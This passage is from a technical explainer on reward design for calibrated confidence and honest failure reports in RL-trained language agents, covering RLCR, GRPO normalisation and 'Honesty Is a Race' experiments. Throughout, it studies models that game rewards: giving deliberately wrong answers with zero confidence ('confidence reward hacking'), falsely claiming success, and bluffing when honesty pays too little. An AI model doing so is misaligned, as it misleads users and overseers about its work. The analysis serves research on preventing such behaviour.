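The paper's main theorem has two parts. The first is that, for any given answer, the model earns the most on average by stating its true probability of being correct. To see why, write out the average penalty:

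$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the agent states confidence q. The slope of the average penalty with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the penalty is smallest at q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). Subtracting this from the average correctness reward, p, leaves p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so among answers with accurately stated confidence, the one most likely to be correct earns the most on average.

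Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that many questions had no certain answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

| Test questions | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, RLCR |
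|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths (separate training run) | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The calibration term barely reduced accuracy, but on unfamiliar datasets the stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. Later work, including *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on the same reward.

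Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show how to build rewards for calibrated confidence by averaging over thresholds for declining. Suppose we score one answer under many versions of the "I don't know" rule, each with its own threshold t and a matching penalty of t/(1 − t). A model that states confidence q counts as answering when t is below q and as declining otherwise. If the weight on each threshold is 2(1 − t), the average is exactly the RLCR reward.

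In principle, a user could take an RLCR model and ignore any answer with a confidence below λ/(1 + λ). Mohamadi and colleagues compared this filtering with Reinforced Hesitation on MATH. The two scored about the same at λ = 0, and Reinforced Hesitation scored 1.5 to 4.4 points per hundred problems higher for λ between 1 and 5. At λ = 10, filtering left 42.7% correct answers and 2.6% wrong ones, while the model trained for that penalty gave 62.9% and 2.8%. The cutoff at λ = 10 is 0.91, where small errors in stated confidence matter a great deal. The advantage of confidence scores is that every user can use the same model, however serious an error is for them.

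Using tools can make an agent more or less overconfident, depending on the tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a 3-billion-parameter model got wrong both with and without tools. On HotpotQA, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.86 without tools and 0.97 after training with web search. On maths problems from MATH-500, it was 0.97 without tools and 0.89 after training with a code interpreter. They attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives, since search returns plausible but noisy text, while running code can show that an answer is wrong. Coding agents should therefore be less prone to this overconfidence, provided they run their code.

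The outcome grader must also be reliable. RLCR compared answers with known solutions. If a judge model decides the outcome C instead, the agent learns to predict the judge's verdict. If the judge passes 40% of broken repairs regardless of the report, the agent scores highest on average by stating 40% confidence in a repair it knows is broken.

### Why the calibration penalty cannot have a large weight

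Now multiply the calibration penalty by a weight k. Stating the true probability is still the best choice of q, but the average reward for an attempt becomes

$$p - kp(1-p)$$

The slope of the reward with respect to p is 1 − k + 2kp, which has its minimum of 1 − k at p = 0. The reward therefore rises with p everywhere only if k is at most 1. If k is greater than 1, a better answer earns less than a worse one over some range of p.

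At k = 2 the average reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A model with a 25% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.125 if it gives its best answer and honestly states 25% confidence. It can get exactly 0 by discarding that answer, giving one it knows is wrong, and honestly stating zero confidence.

For any k above 1, deliberately wrong answers score better when p is below 1 − 1/k, the same threshold as in the "I don't know" rule with λ = k − 1. Giving the calibration penalty too much weight therefore recreates the option to decline, except that the user gets a wrong answer labelled as worthless instead of an "I don't know".

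Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They confirm the limit of k = 1 and report that models trained with hackable rewards learned to do it selectively on practical datasets. In the extreme case, Damani and colleagues dropped the correctness reward and trained on calibration alone. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

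Some calibration scores have no safe weight. The logarithmic score penalises a correct answer by −ln q, which grows without limit as q approaches 0. With a weight of 1, an honest attempt earns less than a deliberate error whenever p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. Trained with the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Trained with the Brier score, it guessed correctly 34.4% of the time. But on HotpotQA the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy with no sign of deliberate errors, so models do not always learn to make such errors when the reward favours them.

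Even k = 1 leaves little reward for trying hard problems. An attempt with a 10% chance of success earns 0.01 on average, against 0 for a deliberate failure, and any cost of effort could outweigh the difference. Xuan and colleagues point out that the lowest reward for a correct answer then equals the highest reward for a wrong one. They tried k = 1/3, which raises the value of the 10% attempt to 0.07. They also designed a reward that gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

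$$R = C\left[1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right)\right] - (1-C)\,\beta_2 q^2$$

The model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true probability of success only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. In experiments with search agents, rewards of this kind cut calibration error by up to 68%, and the separated version kept accuracy close to what training on correctness alone achieved.

### The same limit for an honesty weight

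A weighted sum of T and H has a similar ceiling when the agent cannot tell whether it succeeded. When the agent knew the outcome, a large honesty weight did not change the reward for succeeding, because the agent could always report accurately. An unsure agent risks its honesty score whichever report it makes. It could avoid that risk by deliberately leaving the program broken and saying so, which earns 0.2 + 0.9w. At w = 2 that is 2.0, while a genuine attempt with a 40% chance of success earns at most 1.78.

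When p is low, the better report after a genuine attempt is failure, and the attempt earns

$$0.2 + 0.9w + p(0.5 - 0.6w)$$

A higher chance of success raises this only if w is below about 0.83. The break-even weight is 0.5, so the safe range in the running example is 0.5 to 0.83. A developer could choose the cautious weight of 1.67 without measuring G, but it is twice the upper limit.

The safe weights range from G/(d − f) to S/(d − f), and both ends depend on the judge. S is what a working repair adds when the agent reports failure, here 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A safe weight therefore exists only if the judge responds more to the work than to the claim. If tests alone decide T, then G is 0 and S is 1, so every weight up to 1.67 is safe. If the honesty checker is also perfect, the limit is 1, the same as for RLCR.

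An agent that can test its work can usually find out whether it succeeded. When it can't test its work, the honesty score could give full marks for a statement such as "I changed the function but could not run the tests". The checker would then have to confirm that the agent could not run them. Otherwise, an agent could skip tests it was able to run and still get full marks for honesty.

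## Does the training algorithm keep the weight that was chosen?

The weights calculated so far are based on average rewards, but GRPO converts rewards into credit within each group of attempts before training on them. This conversion can cancel the honesty weight or change how large it must be for an admission to earn more than a false claim.

### How GRPO can erase a weight

GRPO first computes each attempt's total reward, r = T + wH. It then subtracts the group average and divides by the group's standard deviation, s, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from their average:

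$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The result is the attempt's credit, usually called its advantage.

Suppose tests determine T and four attempted repairs all fail, so T is 0 for each. Two attempts admit failure and pass the honesty check, while the other two claim success and fail it. The rewards are w, w, 0 and 0. Their average and standard deviation are both w/2, so each admission gets an advantage of +1 and each false claim gets −1. Because w cancels out, a weight of 0.01 produces the same update as a weight of 10.

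The division also strengthens a push towards lying. Suppose a judge model gives the false claims a T of 0.5 and the admissions 0.2, and the honesty weight is 0.29. The false claims total 0.50 and the admissions 0.49. After the division, the false claims still get +1 and the admissions −1, the same as they would with no honesty weight, when the lead would be 0.30 instead of 0.01. At a weight of 0.31, the signs swap.

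Li and colleagues give the general rule in an appendix to their work on Trust-Anchored Gating. If K of the n attempts in a group earn a higher reward and the rest earn a lower one, the advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}} \quad \text{and} \quad -\sqrt{\frac{K}{n-K}}$$

Both expressions depend only on how many attempts received each reward, not on the size of the gap between the two rewards. The rarer outcome gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. With one admission and three caught lies, the admission gets +1.73 and each lie gets −0.58.

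The weight matters again once the group contains a third reward value. Suppose one of the four repairs works and its report is honest, one fails and admits it, and two fail and claim success. With tests for T and no checker errors, the advantages are:

| Attempt | w = 0.01 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| Candid admission | −0.56 | 0.30 |
| Each false claim | −0.58 | −0.90 |

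With an honesty weight of 0.01, GRPO discourages admitting failure almost as much as lying when some attempts at a task succeed. The honesty score therefore has little effect on those tasks, but it has its full effect on tasks that every attempt fails.

### When this helps honesty and when it hurts

Erasing the weight helps when tests decide T and the agent fails often. Every group of failures that contains both caught lies and accepted admissions then pushes the agent towards honesty, even if the developer cautiously gave honesty a small weight.

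GRPO's rescaling does harm when the judge scores false claims slightly higher and the checker gives every report in the group the same verdict. The honesty scores then cancel out, and GRPO scales up the gap in the judge's scores until it counts as much as a large gap would, even if it is only 0.01.

The training algorithm also magnifies checker errors. Suppose all four repairs work and all four reports are honest, but the checker wrongly flags one. The flagged attempt gets −1.73 at any positive weight. With a false alarm rate of 10%, exactly one such error occurs in 29% of these groups. Lowering the weight therefore protects long, accurate reports less than the average rewards suggest.

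The honesty reward sometimes has no effect on training. If T is pass or fail, the agent always claims success, and the checker makes no errors, then H equals T on every attempt. The total is then (1 + w)T, which gives the same advantages as T alone after normalisation. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves more generally that a bonus has no effect after normalisation if it only stretches or shifts the existing rewards.

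Training runs have shown a small side reward growing in this way. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, with a large reward for finishing the task and a small one for predicting the next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the differences in their rewards came from the prediction reward. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for this reward, and all three runs ended with a task success rate of 1% or less because the agents had settled into behaviour that made their surroundings easy to predict. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to about the level reached without the prediction reward.

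An honesty reward could have a similar side effect. An agent that does very little has little to misreport, so in a group of failures the shortest attempts may pass the honesty check most often, and GRPO would favour them at any weight. However, Wang's prediction reward came from the agent's own predictions of its surroundings, and the agent could raise it without getting closer to finishing the task, whereas an agent can work seriously on a task and still report accurately.

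The size of the penalty for wrong answers can also stop mattering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analysed the "I don't know" rule, which gives a wrong answer a penalty of λ. If a model declines so often that a group of eight responses contains at most one answer, that answer's advantage is +2.65 when correct and −2.65 when wrong, whatever λ is. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if λ was set to 4.5 to make the threshold 82%. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on MATH did respond to larger penalties, but they still answered most questions, so they were outside this extreme case.

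Li and colleagues modelled a hard main reward and an easy secondary one to calculate how much GRPO's division changes the largest safe secondary weight. When no attempt can earn both rewards, average rewards favour the main goal as long as the secondary weight, as a fraction of the main weight, is below the chance of achieving that goal. Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average but does not divide, keeps this limit. With groups of eight, GRPO raises the limit from 0.7 to 0.88 when the chance is 70%, but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.21 or less when the chance is 30%. In the 30% case, if the model starts out mostly pursuing the secondary reward, even one thousandth of the main weight is too large. The same weight can therefore be safe on easy tasks and unsafe on hard ones.

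### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues see a different fault in GRPO, which is that it gives the same advantages to groups they think should be treated differently. Suppose a group has two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one attempt earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other attempt earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version used above.)

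Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them. For T and H, the formula is

$$A_i = \frac{T_i - \bar{T}}{s_T} + w\,\frac{H_i - \bar{H}}{s_H}$$

where $s_T$ and $s_H$ are the standard deviations of the two scores within the group. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. Before that step, earning one reward gives ±0.71 and earning both gives ±1.41.

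Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores in *BalCapRLa*. They prove that, with the other attempts held fixed, GRPO treats two sets of scores the same if their weighted totals are equal. They also applied GDPO to image captions, with rewards for correctness, coverage and writing quality, and found that it worked better than GRPO.

If the developer chose the honesty weight deliberately, though, two attempts with the same total should get the same credit. A weight of 1, for example, means that 0.3 points of honesty are worth 0.3 points of task success.

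GDPO also does not separate every case that GRPO confuses. Liu and colleagues give the example of three attempts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GRPO gives none of them credit because every total is 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives them none either, contrary to what the paper says, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. These scores can arise when two attempts lie and fool the judge but not the checker, and the third makes an admission that the checker passes but the judge fails.

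In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. The table shows averages over five runs in which they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required format.

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
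| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row shows that simply dropping the division by the standard deviation can fail. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The difference in scale between the rewards may also have contributed, since the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. In groups where correctness doesn't vary, the division boosts the format reward to full strength. An honesty reward with a small weight could depend on the same boost.

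On maths problems with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 53.1% on the AIME competition, compared with 50.2% for GRPO. Only 0.2% of its answers were over the limit, compared with 2.1% for GRPO. Before training, the model scored 55.4% but exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time, so both methods shortened answers but lost some accuracy in doing so.

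The weights had little effect in these runs. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. Liu and colleagues explain that training tends to optimize the easier reward whatever its weight, and they recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one is earned. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, GDPO's AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers overlong, and changes to the weight had a steadier effect.

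This advice would be backwards for honesty. On a hard task, reporting accurately is usually easier than producing a working repair, so the honesty score would count only if the repair worked.

### Evidence against separate normalisation

Verma tried a similar but separate method, also called GDPO, that normalised each part of the search agent's reward individually. None of the four versions beat the existing agent, which used a single, gated reward. Verma blames correlation between the rewards. An attempt that searches well tends to use its sources well but also costs more, so the separately normalised rewards partly cancel.

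Not all of the failures are relevant to that explanation. One version crashed and another ran out of memory at about step 213, and Verma did not record a best score for the first two. However, Li and colleagues' experiments point to the same explanation, since MO-GRPO, which also normalises each reward separately, failed in all four of their maths settings.

Honesty and task scores are prone to the cancellation that Verma describes. On failed tasks, false claims score higher on T and lower on H, so the two normalised scores pull in opposite directions. When the scores are normalised separately, which one has the larger effect depends on their weights and spreads, and no longer on how much the judge favours false claims.

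### Methods that account for correlation

Two methods from late 2026 use the correlation between rewards to correct different things. One of them, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), changes only the divisor in GRPO's formula. GRPO divides by a standard deviation that depends mostly on whichever reward has the widest range. CorrGRPO instead divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1. The weights keep their chosen ratio within a group, and a reward with a large scale no longer determines how much the group counts in training.

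Hu and colleagues tested this on programming with seven rewards. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 51.5% of problems on four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. On the benchmark it was trained on, it solved 24.1%, compared with 15.8% for GRPO, but fewer of its programs ran without an error (80.7% against 85.5%).

With only two rewards, the new divisor can fall almost to zero when honesty and task success conflict. If the judge scores both false claims above both admissions, and the checker catches both lies and accepts both admissions, T and H have a correlation of −1. The correlations then add up to zero, and only a small constant prevents division by zero. The advantages would be enormous unless the developer capped them.

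*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* addresses the opposite concern, that correlated rewards count their shared variation more than once. If successful attempts also tend to have honest reports, a plain sum of normalised scores rewards that pattern through both terms. The method, WAS-PO, transforms the normalised scores into uncorrelated components, then applies the weights to those components.

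This can reverse a reward. With weights a and b, where a is the larger, WAS-PO gives the lighter reward a negative weight when the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a maths experiment with those weights, the correlation was about 0.98 early in training, and the reward for correct formatting, which had the 0.3 weight, fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

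An agent that always claims success would create the same conditions. Its reports would be honest when it succeeded and dishonest when it failed, so T and H would be almost perfectly correlated across a batch. If honesty had the smaller weight, WAS-PO would then penalise the agent's first admissions of failure for being honest. A gate would also raise the correlation between T and H.

WAS-PO's benefits are also uncertain. It reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired tool-calling runs with three or four rewards, but its accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower. With two rewards, as in the case of T and H, even its training reward was lower than GDPO's.

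A weight can also change during training for reasons other than correlation. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts GDPO's weights according to how close the model is to mastering each reward. If applied to honesty, this method could reduce the effective weight once most reports are accurate, when the remaining lies might be the hardest to catch.

### What happens to the break-even weight

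The effect on the running example can be calculated exactly for groups of four failed repairs in which two reports are false claims and two are admissions. Suppose T is always 0.5 for a false claim and 0.2 for an admission, and the false alarm rate is 10%. The table shows the honesty weight at which false claims and admissions have the same average advantage.

| Method | Break-even weight, 70% catch rate | Break-even weight, 30% catch rate |
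|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average only (Dr. GRPO) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 0.30 | none |
| Normalise T and H separately (GDPO) | 1.58 | 4.54 |

Dr. GRPO keeps the original break-even weights because it multiplies every difference in reward by the same amount. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise identifies the division, not the subtraction, as the step that changes what the algorithm optimises.

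GRPO's division helps honesty when the checker catches 70% of lies and hurts it when the checker catches only 30%. At the 70% rate, the checker catches both lies and accepts both admissions in 40% of groups. Training on those groups favours the admissions at full strength once the weight exceeds 0.3. At the 30% rate, the checker accepts all four reports in 40% of groups, and training on those groups favours the false claims at full strength whatever the weight.

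Larger groups reduce this shift because their standard deviations vary less from group to group. In very large groups with the same mix of reports, the break-even weights return to 0.5 and 1.5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found a related distortion with a reward for diverse answers, where dividing by the standard deviation moved the final mix of answers by up to 0.19. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that this division also moves the threshold at which models stop bluffing.

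GDPO's shift remains in large groups because GDPO turns the judge's preference for false claims into +1 and −1, however small the claim gain is. With a claim gain of 0.03 and a 70% catch rate, Dr. GRPO would need a weight of 0.05, but GDPO would need 1.58. In large groups, GDPO's break-even weight is roughly the original one multiplied by $s_H/s_T$, which is about 3.3 here because the task scores are close together. If the judge could only pass or fail each repair, and passed 50% of false claims and 20% of admissions, $s_H$ and $s_T$ would be nearly equal and the break-even weight would be about 0.51.

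A developer who wants to keep the calculated weight can therefore subtract the group average without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Dividing the summed rewards by one standard deviation for the whole batch also works, because it scales every group equally.

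## Do trained models turn honest where the arithmetic predicts?

With a weight above break-even, admitting failure earns more on average than falsely claiming success. A model trained with that weight may still not learn to admit failure, because training moves in small, noisy steps and the model's abilities change along the way. *Honesty Is a Race*, by Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov, comes closest to testing this. They trained small language models to choose between an answer that always earned a modest reward and an honest answer that could earn more, but only if the model could support it.

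### The tasks and the prediction

In the code task, the model reads a short Python function and its specification, then decides whether the function is correct. Half of the functions contain a bug. For example, one function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression but multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. The model can call a function buggy and give an input on which it fails. In the example, that input could be the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, where the function returns 7 instead of 9. A program runs the function on the input, and the model earns r if the function fails and nothing otherwise. The model can also call the function correct, which earns b without any check, even if the function is buggy and the answer is a bluff.

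The main task uses logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules, where the model decides whether a goal follows from them. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b for claiming that the goal follows without a valid proof, to make the puzzles imitate the code task. To show that a goal does not follow, the model has to list everything that does, and it receives r if the list is right. The third task is grade-school maths, where "I don't know" is the sure option and a bluff is a false claim of ignorance.

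Let p be the share of the model's supported honest answers that pass the check before reinforcement learning. An honest answer then earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. If k of the n attempts in a GRPO group are bluffs, the average advantages are

$$\text{bluff: } \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr) \qquad\qquad \text{honest answer: } \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

When pr/b is above 1, every mixed group favours the honest answer, so honesty is predicted to survive. For the maths task, this condition is Chow's rule. The formulas apply to GRPO without division by the standard deviation, which is the version used in the experiments. The division is calculated to lower the threshold to about 0.77 for one of the starting models, but no model was trained with it.

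In the running example, the false claim corresponds to the bluff and gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.3w, while the admission corresponds to the honest answer and gets 0.2 + 0.9w. The ratio of the admission's reward to the false claim's is 0.80 at w = 0.3, 1 at the break-even weight of 0.5, and 1.38 at w = 1. Only whether the ratio is above or below 1 carries over, because its size can change without affecting training. Adding 1 to every reward would not change what GRPO learns, but it would lower the ratio at w = 1 from 1.38 to 1.17.

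These models also judged programs that someone else had written, whereas an agent reports on its own work. All attempts in a group judged the same program, so the correct verdict was the same for each, but four attempts at a repair can include both successes and failures.

### Where honesty survived

For cases where the sure answer is false, Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as the share that received the honest verdict. For maths, they used the share of problems that the model answered. They counted a run as surviving if honesty was at least 60% at the last evaluation, and as collapsed if it was at most 20%. Two of the seven conditions began with extra training that rewarded only answers with valid support, so that b was zero. This extra training, which they call sharpening, raised p.

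| Task | Starting model | p | pr/b at which every run collapsed | pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two-level proofs | The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned for longer | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | The same, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
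| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, fine-tuned | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code | Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuned | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Of the six ranges with both a lower and an upper end, four contain 1 and two lie below it. That is a good result for a prediction with no fitted constants, but the ranges are imprecise. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder called none of the buggy programs buggy at steps 30 and 40, and only 39% of them by step 100, so the run counts as neither survival nor collapse. Most ends of the ranges rest on one run each, as does every result for code. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps at a time.

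The maths runs show how sharply behaviour can change with the penalty for a wrong answer, λ. Under the rewards Mohamadi and colleagues used, the model is predicted to stop answering when λ exceeds 2.34. At a quarter of that threshold, it declined 1% to 3% of the problems. At four times the threshold, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, however, it still answered 94%.

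### A race between bluffing and improving

The model kept answering because training had made it better at maths. Its accuracy on the problems it answered rose from 70% to above 75%, the threshold at which answering became worthwhile under that penalty. Similarly, a check that rewards only well-supported honest answers trains the model to support them better, which raises p.

To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the check with a lottery. The lottery gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability p, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The two rewards had the same average at the start, but the lottery did not reward improvement. The table shows honesty at the end of the logic runs.

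| Proof depth | pr/b | Honesty with the check | Honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.80 | 0% (two runs) | 0% |
| Two levels | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| Two levels | 0.95 | 68% to 85% (four runs) | 0% to 1% (four runs) |
| Two levels | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| Three levels | 0.92 | 20% to 47% (three runs) | 0% (three runs) |

In all four checked runs at 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. Meanwhile, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the current value of the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07. Nearly all of the rise in success came from better answers rather than from avoiding hard puzzles.

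Below the threshold, bluffs replace honest answers while the remaining honest answers improve. Honesty recovers if the success rate rises far enough before honest answers disappear. Otherwise, the model has none left to improve. In a simulation fitted to other runs, models trained on two-level puzzles never recovered at a ratio of 0.80, had a 15% to 59% chance of recovering at 0.93, and were almost certain to recover at 0.95. For three-level puzzles at 0.92, the researchers predicted before the runs that each had a 4% to 13% chance of recovery, and none of the three recovered to 60% within 160 steps. They suggest that the same process could explain why the puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 declined nearly everything early in training and later resumed answering.

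An agent has much less to learn when admitting failure takes only one sentence. In the running example, the honesty checker already accepts 90% of admissions, and raising that to 100% would only lower the break-even weight from 0.50 to 0.43. The agent has more room to improve at bluffing. A bluff always earned b in these experiments, but an agent could learn to write false claims that its checker misses, which would favour bluffing over honesty. A developer therefore has little reason to expect honesty to recover at a weight below break-even, unless admissions need evidence that the agent can learn to supply, such as the name of the failing test.

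### Why honesty dips first

Models trained with ratios slightly above 1 bluffed more at first, although the simple comparison predicts that honesty should rise from the start at any ratio above 1. On two-level puzzles with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% at the first evaluations, then returned to between 94% and 98%. The fall was much larger on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that Phi-3.5-mini called buggy fell from 65% to 7%, then recovered to 49% by step 200.

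The cause is the programs that really are correct. On these, "correct" is the right answer, so training pushes the model towards it. At first the model barely separates the two kinds of program, and an update on one kind also shifts its verdict on the other. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the condition for a training step to increase honesty on buggy programs:

$$W_t\,(\tilde{p}\,r - b) > s\,W_o\,c$$

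Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. $W_o$ and $W_t$ measure how undecided the model is on correct and buggy programs, and $c$ is the extra reward for the right answer over the wrong one on a correct program. The coupling $s$ measures how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy programs. It is 0 if updates on correct programs don't move the verdict on buggy ones, and 1 if the model treats every program alike.

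The couplings measured from the starting models' gradients were 0.89 for the Qwen coder and 0.99 for Phi. Honesty on code should therefore rise from the first step only when pr/b is above about 2.1. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks, the right-hand side falls towards zero, and the original threshold of 1 applies.

One run tested this explanation by removing the correct programs from training. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder called 92% of buggy programs buggy after 10 steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But with no correct programs in training, it also called every correct program buggy after 30 steps.

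An agent has the same problem, because its successful repairs teach it to claim success. In the running example, an admission earns 0.6w − 0.3 more than a false claim after a failed repair. After a working repair, a claim of success earns 0.6w + 0.3 more than a mistaken admission. If, as a rough approximation, the agent is equally undecided in both cases and every update affects both alike, working repairs push it toward claiming success more strongly than failed repairs push it toward admitting failure, at any honesty weight. Admissions would then become rarer until the agent learned to tell the cases apart. If the undecided cases included three failed repairs for every working one, admissions would rise from the start only at weights above 1. An early drop in admissions therefore doesn't by itself show that the weight is too low.

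### Paying too much for the honest answer

Spillover also occurs in the other direction, so if the honest verdict on buggy programs is rewarded too heavily, the model starts giving it on correct programs, where it is false. Based on the measured couplings, this should happen above a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models. The table shows how each model classified unseen programs at the end of training.

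| pr/b | Qwen coder: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen coder: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who measured accuracy only on the buggy programs would have judged this the best setting. On an equal mix of correct and buggy programs, the Qwen coder was right 73% of the time before training, 77% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. The logic puzzles showed almost no such effect, partly because a valid proof earned 1, well above the b of 0.6 for an unproved claim. This higher reward kept the model answering correctly when the goal did follow,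 and it put the predicted ceiling on the ratio near 4, above any ratio tested.

The ceiling depends on which rewards the developer raises. Bottman and Oblomkov raised only the reward for the honest verdict on buggy programs. A larger weight in T + wH also raises the reward for accurately reporting success, which discourages mistaken admissions of failure. Under the rough approximation above, with equal numbers of failed and working repairs, no honesty weight would make the agent report failure after a working repair. With three failed repairs for every working one, any weight above 1 would. A separate reward for admitting failure is riskier because it doesn't raise the reward for accurately reporting success.

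*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related danger in a maze task. A small neural network could earn a reward of 1 by reaching the goal, or a smaller fixed reward by retreating to an easily reached safe square. At every fixed reward tested from 0.3 upwards, the network soon retreated every time, although all the mazes were solvable. At 0.2 it still reached the goal in some mazes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 it almost stopped retreating.

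Arora and colleagues attribute the collapse to updates that shrink once a model almost always does the same thing, which leaves too few successes to learn from. Under the calculations for an honesty gate, the reward for admissions could be as high as 0.63 when a serious attempt had a 30% chance of success. Their experiment suggests the workable range could be narrower in training, especially early on, when success is rare.

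### Paying generously, then cutting

A model that has already improved and settled on the right verdict in cases where the sure answer is true should be able to stay honest at a lower ratio. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore tried starting with a high reward for honesty and reducing it later.

On two-level puzzles, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0, then for 100 more at 0.95. When they lowered the ratio, the model's success rate had risen to 0.87, so its own ratio was 1.06. It stayed between 89% and 99% honest at every later evaluation, while models trained at 0.95 throughout fell as low as 6%. Bluffs reappeared after the change, peaked at about 8% of answers, and then declined.

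On three-level puzzles, sharpening served as the generous phase and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. In the next phase, r was 1.39 times b, which gave a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the sharpened one. In three runs, the sharpened model stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. The original model fell to between 4% and 15% before recovering to between 20% and 47%.

The comparison slightly favors the schedule, since the generous phase gave those models 100 or 200 extra steps of training. Each depth also relied on a single model from that phase. When the lottery replaced the check during the generous phase on two-level puzzles, honesty fell to 29% after the cut and then recovered to 83%, so the check seems to have prevented such a drop in the runs that used it.

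For an agent, the schedule would start with a high honesty weight and lower it once reports are reliable. The lower weight should still be above break-even, because plain admissions improve little with practice.

### Do collapsed models still represent the truth?

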